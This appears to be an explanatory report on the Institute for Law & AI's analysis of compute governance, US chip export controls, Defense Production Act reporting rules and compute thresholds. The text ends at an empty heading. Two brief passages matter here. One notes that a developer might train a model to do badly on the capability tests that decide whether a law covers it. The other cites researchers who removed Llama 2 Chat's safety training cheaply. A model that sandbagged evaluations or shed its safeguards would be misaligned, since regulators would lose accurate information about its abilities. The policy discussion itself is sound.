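# The Institute for Law &amp; AI on Compute Governance and Chip Export Controls

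## The institute, computing power and the laws involved

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems raised by artificial intelligence and advises governments, companies and civil society groups on them. Part of its work concerns computing power, or "compute", which means the specialized chips and data centers that developers need to train and run AI systems. Compute is physical and expensive, and only a few companies make the best chips, so many people in AI policy think governments can regulate AI most easily by controlling compute. LawAI's lawyers have put a good deal of work into determining how far American law allows this, because Congress wrote the relevant statutes for other purposes, mainly to deal with weapons, wartime production and foreign enemies.

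The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) began as the Legal Priorities Project. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project at Harvard Law School in 2019, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, to identify the areas where legal research would matter most. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to 2020 and the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school two years earlier. The dates may refer to different moments. The founders looked at subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, decided that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it, and dropped the other subjects. The new name was in use by February 14, 2024, when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial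 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) listed it as one of O'Keefe's two affiliations.

LawAI now has teams for US law and policy, EU law, and longer-range ideas ("Legal Frontiers"), with hubs in Washington and Cambridge, England. It is still small, with core staff growing from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Winter, the director, also teaches law at Cambridge. O'Keefe, the director of research, came from OpenAI, where he led a policy team, and Mackenzie Arnold directs US policy. Charlie Bullock and Suzanne Van Arsdale have contributed repeatedly to the work on compute and federal power. Bullock also writes on the division of authority between Washington and the states, and LawAI published two of his pieces on that subject in December 2025. Van Arsdale was writing with Winter by June 2023, when LawAI published their comments with Kevin Frazier on federal benefit-cost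 analysis.

Readers have to check each LawAI document to see whose views it gives. When California asked for feedback on a draft report about frontier AI, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) put the institute's name in the title of their response, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, but stated that the opinions were their own and did not reflect LawAI's views. The compute paper has a similar notice that being an author implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer. O'Keefe (2024) set out a plan for international AI governance under his own name in *Chips for Peace*, which first appeared in the legal outlet Lawfare, and marked some of its moral claims as personal. Yet LawAI lists Chips for Peace among the concepts that its Legal Frontiers team pioneered.

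### Why compute attracts regulators

O'Keefe was one of nineteen co-authors on the February 2024 paper, which remains a good statement of the general case. Its argument starts from the contrast between chips and the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which can be copied at almost no cost and can't be recalled once they are public. A chip sits in one place, and while one person is using its capacity, nobody else can.

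Compute also strongly affects how capable a model is. Sastry and colleagues cited data showing that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers were also spending far more money, because more compute had reliably produced more capable models.

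The authors then named four properties that make compute governable. The first is that it is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, construction permits and a power supply. A government can therefore find most of the sites where someone could train a frontier model. But finding a site does not reveal what is running inside, so the government also needs laws that require the owner or the developer to report it.

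Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. So a government that can give orders to chip sellers and cloud companies can deny compute to a particular customer or country. The authors contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which was only information.

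Lawyers have made most use of compute's quantifiability. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and a developer can total the arithmetic operations in a training run. A government can therefore write a "compute threshold" into a rule, a number above which some duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold for its main reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million at the time, which put it out of reach of individuals, university labs and start-ups.

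The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. A state with influence over these few firms can affect AI development in countries where it has no authority, and American controls on chip exports depend on this.

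The paper argues that these properties could help a government do three things better: see who is building what ("visibility"), steer resources toward some projects and away from others ("allocation"), and enforce rules ("enforcement"). Visibility could come from mandatory reports by cloud providers and developers or from an international register of AI chips. The allocation proposals include subsidies for beneficial uses, changes to the overall pace of progress, and a joint international AI project. The enforcement ideas are the most drastic. One would limit how many chips can exchange data at full speed, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster from them. Another would build a license into each chip, which would slow down or stop unless the regulator periodically renewed the license. A third would require several parties to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could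 begin, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The authors called these enforcement mechanisms highly speculative, and they disagreed among themselves about which of the paper's proposals were desirable.

They argued for intervening at the training stage, instead of punishing harmful uses as the law does with most products, because deployment is too hard to monitor. Training a dangerous model requires a large, visible facility. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less compute, and anyone can copy the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) once they are released or stolen. Some harms also spread well beyond the place of use, since a pathogen design can be sent as easily as any other file. Even before release, a model could do damage inside the company that built it.

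That argument depends on the premise that danger requires a great deal of compute, and the authors openly acknowledged the ways it can fail. Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. The authors replied that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so the frontier stays governable as long as scaling keeps improving models. This is fair, but it helps only if the worry is about whoever is ahead. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that ability will eventually need so little compute that it falls below any fixed threshold, and compute governance will only have delayed the danger.

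Some systems fall below the compute threshold from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed. The executive order addressed this by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Training compute thresholds also don't capture cheap changes made after training. Sastry and colleagues cited researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip.

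By early 2024 buyers were already trying to get around American chip controls by smuggling chips, using chips just below the legal limits and renting cloud capacity. The authors warned that, over a longer period, denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would weaken the concentration of the supply chain that makes control possible.

They also worried about how governments would use these controls. Reports on computing can expose private data and trade secrets, and someone could abuse the power to switch off compute. They proposed leaving consumer hardware alone, which has little downside, since data-center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022. They would also reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, review thresholds at least once a year, and add ordinary legal safeguards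 such as public comment on proposed rules and court review.

### Three statutes

In its 2024 survey of federal powers, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models would almost certainly need new legislation. But it considered three existing statutes among the most promising sources of partial authority.

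The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the basis for controls on "dual-use" exports, those with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department administers these controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The President does not have to declare an emergency. A transaction can require a license because of the item (BIS keeps a control list with more than 3,000 entries), the recipient (a separate "Entity List" names companies and individuals) or the use the exporter knows or suspects the buyer intends. Software and data can count as items, but, as LawAI noted, the rules generally do not apply to software published without restriction, so they mostly do not cover open-source releases.

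Two features of the export rules matter especially for AI. In an "is informed" letter, BIS notifies a particular company that a given export now needs a license. The letter takes effect without rulemaking, so BIS can place a new restriction on a chipmaker very quickly and without the public comment that Sastry and colleagues wanted as a safeguard. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. An engineer in California may need a license to show controlled design files to a colleague on a work visa.

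The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, applies to domestic industry. It allows the President to make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, to fund new industrial capacity and, under section 705, to demand information. The President has delegated much of this authority to Commerce and other departments. Here too, the government can act without a declared emergency if it judges that the action serves the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. LawAI identified section 705 as the main basis for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The act is temporary, and its 2019 renewal ran until September 2025.

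To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The declaration gives the President broad power to block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents normally use this power by executive order and leave the details to a department, usually the Treasury for sanctions. The foreign-interest requirement is the important limit here, because the President ordinarily could not use IEEPA to regulate an American company training a model for itself on its own chips at home.

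### Two views of international control

All three are national laws, but the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, from July 2024, proposes that these countries and the United States use their shared leverage to form an international bargain. The name echoes President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the structure loosely follows the nuclear nonproliferation system, with AI chips in place of highly enriched uranium.

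Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks, and monitor large compute providers to enforce those standards. Second, they would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries in the Global South, through subsidized access to models, dedicated computing capacity, help with local adaptation, or cash. Third, they would keep high-risk systems from non-members by protecting model weights against theft, by coordinating export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing and dangerous models, and, more speculatively, through mechanisms on the chips themselves. The shared benefits would give states a reason to accept regulation, and the export controls would keep outsiders from undercutting the states that do.

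O'Keefe did not think states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Under his plan, a central organization would set standards and member states would write them into their own law. Inspections, peer review and national intelligence services would detect violations. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

He acknowledged several difficulties. Chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, nobody knows whether verification is possible at a tolerable cost, and governments may be lenient with their own national champions or with AI projects they run themselves. Benefit-sharing is also risky, because a state that receives chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. This last problem looks like the hardest, since the most attractive benefits to share are also the ones a defecting state would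 most want to keep.

Four months later, in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examined whether states have good reason to take on the burden of cooperating in each of nine policy areas. Four factors counted in favor of cooperation: harms that cross borders, the chance for companies to move to the laxest jurisdiction, large differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and the need for systems and rules to work together. LawAI posted the paper among its research articles, and the Centre for Future Generations named LawAI on its page for the paper as one of six collaborating institutions.

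Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. The first finding supports O'Keefe, whose safety commitment relies on monitoring those providers. The second is awkward for him because the rest of his plan depends on the ability to withhold chips.

The two works conflict less than they appear to, because Dennis and colleagues were ranking areas by how much each gains from international governance, while O'Keefe wanted chip controls as leverage for the rest of the bargain. A few supplier states could exercise that leverage by coordinating among themselves, much as Western countries did through COCOM, their Cold War export control committee. Still, O'Keefe expected those states to want formal procedures eventually, partly to restrain the most powerful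 member, and he wanted membership open to most countries willing to accept the terms. The more formal and open the plan becomes, the more the doubts about internationalizing chip distribution apply to it.

No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, reported that international compute proposals were at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April 2026. It found that they depend on tools not yet reliable enough for governments to use, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The United States already had export controls, which can begin working without that technology.

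## Reporting on large training runs, 2023 to 2026

The government learns little from export controls about what an American company trains in its own data centers. President Biden tried to fill that gap in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general models that could seriously threaten security or safety. The reports would cover the companies' training runs, their protection of model weights and their red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Congress had passed no law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act.

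### LawAI's survey of existing powers

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which LawAI published in July 2024 with Charlie Bullock as lead author, examined how much the executive branch could do without new legislation. It compared each power with a regime it called "AI Oversight", in which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of frontier models, and would license the models' spread. It concluded that existing law could not support the whole regime and that, in the vast majority of cases, a president should not create a licensing program of that size without Congress.

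The long answer listed powers in order of likely relevance, with some far-fetched ones included deliberately. It described in words, not percentages, how likely the government was to use each power. It gave no estimate of each power's chances in court, because those would depend too much on how an agency went about using it. A high place on the list therefore reflects a prediction about politics as much as about law.

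The government was already using the DPA's information-gathering provisions, export controls, and IEEPA's emergency powers over foreign transactions. LawAI thought it reasonably likely that the government would also use the DPA's powers over contracts and subsidies, and attach safety conditions to federal money.

The funding idea is one of the legally stronger ones. Courts let a president set terms for federal contracts if the terms have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement, and LawAI considered that test lenient enough for AI safety conditions to pass. A contract clause could, for example, forbid a company from releasing an advanced model until someone had reviewed it. Companies could avoid the conditions by turning down federal work, though the government might still reach some of them by barring its contractors from dealing with companies that refused.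 Attaching conditions to grants would be harder for a president, because that power ultimately belongs to Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission came further down. It can demand confidential business information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing. LawAI thought the commission might help track model development but was unlikely to license it. LawAI also thought the government was unlikely to use section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the President to close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Those devices could arguably include data centers, but no president has used the section. The Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model that could work out nuclear weapons data from public sources, although a licensing rule on that basis could violate the First Amendment.

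### The argument over section 705

Biden's order did not name the part of the DPA it relied on. LawAI inferred that the order relied on section 705, because its phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording and because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the program as a survey. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he judges necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act.

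BIS, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, had mostly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments", which are surveys of a defense-related industry at one point in time. It had surveyed the American AI sector once before, in 1994. Biden wanted companies to report on an "ongoing basis", with no end date. LawAI called this unusual and said such an aggressive peacetime use raised potentially troubling questions of executive overreach. It noted that President George H.W. Bush, on signing the Act's renewal in 1992, had objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies.

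Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists went further and questioned whether the order was legal, arguing in part that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI replied that section 705 does not require one. At most, the information has to be relevant to the "national defense", which Congress has defined to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Federal agencies already listed several kinds of AI as potentially significant to national security.

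The critics also argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI answered that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding, and that a court was unlikely to find a dangerous new technology's security flaws irrelevant to a law meant to promote national security. It also pointed to a 2018 precedent, when BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the Air Force's C-17 aircraft. More than ten pages of that study dealt with spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

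This reply works well for a reporting requirement, which doesn't restrict training, but it would be a weaker defense of a rule that stopped a company from training a model. The C-17 is also a military aircraft, and a commercial chatbot is further from anything the DPA's drafters had in mind. The harder legal question may be how the reporting requirement connects to the DPA. Section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the DPA, so the government has to explain what it might do under the DPA with a company's red-team results.

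### Allocating chips and checking cloud customers

LawAI also described two ways the DPA might support a partial licensing system. Besides giving government contracts priority, the text of Title I lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defense. Under this allocation power, BIS could direct scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that did not meet them to prioritize work that did not involve dangerous frontier models.

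LawAI rated Title I as a whole reasonably likely to play some part in AI oversight, but thought this use of it unlikely. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when federal agencies used the priority power to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. If a pandemic did not prompt a president to ration goods under Title I, a possible danger from future AI models probably would not either. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the statute also requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

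Section 708 of the Act also lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies, and gives companies that act under them a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that AI developers could use such agreements to share safety information, adopt common standards or even pause large training runs together. LawAI said developers had avoided such cooperation because they feared antitrust enforcement.

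Biden's order relied on IEEPA for its rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A foreign developer who cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them without the chips leaving the United States. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and Biden used one that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

BIS proposed the cloud rule on January 29, 2024. It would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign party that could result in the training of an advanced model usable for malicious cyber activity. LawAI noted that this had caused much less controversy than the use of the DPA. That is understandable, since IEEPA is meant for regulating dealings with foreigners.

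LawAI thought the government could use IEEPA more broadly, for instance by requiring an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the statute exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would treat model weights as informational materials.

### The September 2024 proposal

When LawAI finished its survey, the public knew almost nothing about how Commerce was carrying out the DPA part of the order. BIS gave the details on September 11, 2024, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS had sent selected companies a mandatory survey on January 26 of that year, and the rule would replace it with regular reports.

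The duty would fall on any "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted too. Two activities would trigger it:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, for any AI model
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

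A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data, for which Biden's order set a lower threshold. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second could reach the 10^26-operation model threshold in about 29 days. This assumes that it runs at 40% of its peak, a reasonable figure for a large training run, and so performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster threshold corresponds to around 100,000 H100s. A company with only 20,000 would not have to report its cluster, but at the same 40% it could still pass the model threshold in about five months.

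Companies would email BIS by the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, listing any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that no longer had any reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

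The questions would cover training activities and their security, who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. BIS wanted to know whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It also reserved the right to ask about other topics, writing in the proposal that its questions "may not be limited to" those listed. The answers would be confidential.

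BIS spent much of the document connecting this to the defense industry, and its reasoning resembles LawAI's. BIS argued that because makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software were adopting AI, the government needed to know whether American developers were producing suitable models and whether it should stimulate more development. Military users also needed reliable models that an enemy could not sabotage. BIS also wanted to know what hostile states or terrorists might do with the models, so that it could decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counter them. The first reason is close to what the DPA has always been for, but the last requires a longer argument.

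### Bullock's forecast and the public comments

LawAI does not appear to have filed a formal comment with BIS. Its public response was a blog post under one lawyer's name, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Bullock argued that the rule mattered, even though it asked companies for little more than a few emails, because it would give BIS practice in collecting and understanding safety information, which most of the more ambitious plans for regulating frontier AI would require officials to do. Developers were already sharing some information voluntarily, but the rule would let BIS decide what they shared and when, and seek penalties if they refused.

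The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum fine for refusing a DPA information request at $10,000, which is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The Act also allows up to a year in prison for willful refusal, which would probably worry executives more.

Bullock's legal assessment of this power was more confident than the July survey's. He found nothing in the DPA to stop a survey from continuing indefinitely, and wrote that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to make a reasonable case that it was illegal. He pointed out that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. The second example supports his argument less than it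 seems to, because the committee that reviews foreign purchases has its own section of the Act, and the Congressional Research Service treats its work as separate from the rest of the DPA.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, took the opposite view in its comment to BIS, arguing that the DPA is an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defense production. But a lawsuit would probably have to come from a company required to report, and Bullock noted that none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

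Other commenters argued mostly about the design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no good justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Each notice would cover only the next six months, so annual notices would leave out half the year. A company with a large enough cluster can finish a reportable run in a month, so it could plan and complete one between two deadlines even with quarterly notices.

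In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation accepted that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but called computing power a poor measure of risk. The center also worried about open-source projects, where ownership of a model may be unclear and informal contributors cannot handle legal paperwork. This problem was fairly remote at 10^26 operations, because a loose group of volunteers could not pay for a run that large. A large company that planned to publish its weights would still face odd questions about how it was protecting them.

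Several groups that favor AI regulation wanted the rule to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a wider reporting duty, a confidential channel for company workers and a registry of large collections of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a way for individual employees and outside parties to report voluntarily. Both proposals address a real weakness, since BIS would otherwise depend on the companies' own accounts of their tests.

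The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the quarterly schedule and the compute thresholds, at least for now, but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Bullock also thought an act of Congress would be ideal, but he expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon and wrote that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them.

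### From mandatory reports to voluntary arrangements

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. Neither the reporting rule nor the cloud rule was final by then, and neither seems to have been finalized since. Bullock had named the right condition, but he was wrong to expect that BIS would soon adopt the reporting rule. His analysis concentrated on whether anyone would sue, and the rule failed for political reasons before a court could consider it.

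The revocation removed Biden's instruction to Commerce but did not settle the legal argument. Section 705 and a 2012 order delegating that power to the department stayed in place, so a later president could order similar reports again. The cloud proposal also rested on an order Trump issued on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term, which directed Commerce to write customer-identification rules for cloud companies.

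Congress has lately renewed section 705 of the Defense Production Act for only months at a time. The Act's main powers lapsed in October 2025. A law passed that November extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense act of December 2025 extended them again, to September 30, 2026, according to the report's 2026 update. Section 708, on voluntary agreements, is one of a few provisions that do not expire.

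A Senate Appropriations Committee draft of a stopgap spending bill, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), dated August 2, would have briefly extended the DPA again, to December 11, 2026. The bill that the House took up on September 1, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has a division with the same title, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law the next day. If the final law kept the draft's DPA extension, as seems likely, section 705 is in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire within days.

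The pending DPA Modernization Act would give the DPA a longer renewal, to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000 and stop the President from using the power to obtain sensitive personal data. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. LawAI's idea of allocating chips to licensed companies, which would already require an unusually bold president, would then also require a declared emergency.

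The Trump administration has meanwhile turned to voluntary arrangements. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not release information about how the framework operates.

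On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

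The June framework could give officials direct access to a model, whereas the BIS rule offered only the developer's answers about it. But that access comes shortly before release, while BIS would usually have heard about a large run before it began. A model that a company keeps for internal use might never come under the framework. Companies are also formally free to refuse, so Bullock's complaint about the earlier voluntary commitments, that developers decide what to share and when, still applies. Commerce does have other means of pressure, however, and on June 12 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

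## Legal limits set by computing power, 2024 to 2026

Biden's order and the BIS proposal both set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same figure in its controls on model weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, 2025) is LawAI's fullest argument for basing rules on compute thresholds. Heim was also a lead author of the 2024 compute paper.

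### What a threshold is for

Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models need a way to choose which models to examine. Testing every model would be expensive, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Pistillo and colleagues wanted lawmakers to use training compute as an initial filter. Lawmakers would presume that a model above the threshold is more likely to have dangerous abilities, including ones nobody has noticed, and would require its developer to report it, test it or guard it more carefully.

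This presumption relies on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. One reply is that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The jumps are a good reason to look closely at each larger model, but they also mean that a regulator can't predict from a compute figure which ability will appear next.

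Tests of a model's abilities measure risk more directly than training compute does, but they are a poor way to decide whether a law applies. Evaluators can choose different tests and reach different answers, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer might even train a model to do badly on the tests that decide whether it is covered. Training compute is a single number that a company can work out in advance, and a high threshold exempts small developers. The paper therefore proposed using compute to decide which developers must run tests, and using the test results to inform what happens next.

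The EU's AI Act mostly follows this order. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

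N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

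The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows that this run will exceed a 10^26 threshold by 2%, and it knows how to avoid that. Cutting the training data to 16.5 trillion tokens would bring the total down to 9.9 × 10^25 and hardly make the model worse. Pistillo and colleagues argued that compute thresholds are difficult to evade because less compute means a less capable model. Their argument is right about large reductions, but a company close to the threshold needs only a small one.

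Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The article cites research estimating that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 5.1 × 10^25 operations after nine months and about 6.4 × 10^24 after three years. The compute needed for an equally capable model would fall below the American threshold in about eight days and below the EU's in two and a half years.

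The formula also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion per token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The right estimate, based on the 37 billion, is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 18 times too high.

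Laws also differ on which operations count. The article uses "training compute" for the final pre-training run, when the model learns from a large general dataset. The EU adds the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The difference matters because improvements that take little compute after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. The article suggests setting a threshold low enough to leave a safety buffer. A regulator worried about what a model can do at 10^26 operations would have to set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 to allow for the full 30-fold gain. That would cover many more developers and create more work for both them and the regulator.

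Officials also can't easily check the compute figure a company reports. The authors thought officials could verify it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bills. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, American and British regimes have no independent technical way to confirm reported compute or find out whether a developer left out a run.

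### Rules that lose track of their purpose

Pistillo and colleagues expected any threshold to need updating, and warned that slow updates had made earlier legal definitions of new technology useless or even counterproductive. They wanted legislatures to let regulators change the threshold and to require reviews at fixed intervals. Congress could also allow an agency to put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments. Pistillo and colleagues were less sure about "effective compute", which would adjust the compute figure for algorithmic progress as economists adjust prices for inflation, because there is no agreed way to calculate it.

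LawAI calls the underlying problem governance misspecification, which its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines as occurring when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The term comes from technical AI safety research, where a system can score highly on a badly chosen measure without doing what its designers wanted.

Copyright law has a clear example in the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to protect music sales from perfect digital copies. The Act made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties and install a system that blocked copies of copies. But Congress defined those recorders partly by the kind of recording they copied from, and the definition left out computer hard drives. In 1999, in the recording industry's suit against Diamond Multimedia, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the company's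 Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it took its songs from a hard drive. Music copying was moving to computers, while the Act still applied to a type of machine that few people went on to buy.

Something similar happened to American chip controls, and much faster. BIS's rule of October 2022 required a license to send an advanced chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
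- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license under this rule. In 2023 the company did the same with its newer H100, cutting the transfer rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800. The H800's 16-bit score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

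The transfer limit made some sense as a proxy. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections waste time. The mistake was to require both conditions, because a manufacturer could then avoid the rule by giving up whichever property its customers would miss least. Good engineering can also make up for slow connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them.

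BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the transfer-rate test, so a score of 4,800 alone triggered the license requirement, and the A800 and H800 both needed licenses. The revised rule also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. Otherwise a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones.

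BIS was able to correct its proxy in about a year because Congress had already given it the power to write and change export rules. A threshold written into a statute is much harder to correct.

### Hooker's criticism

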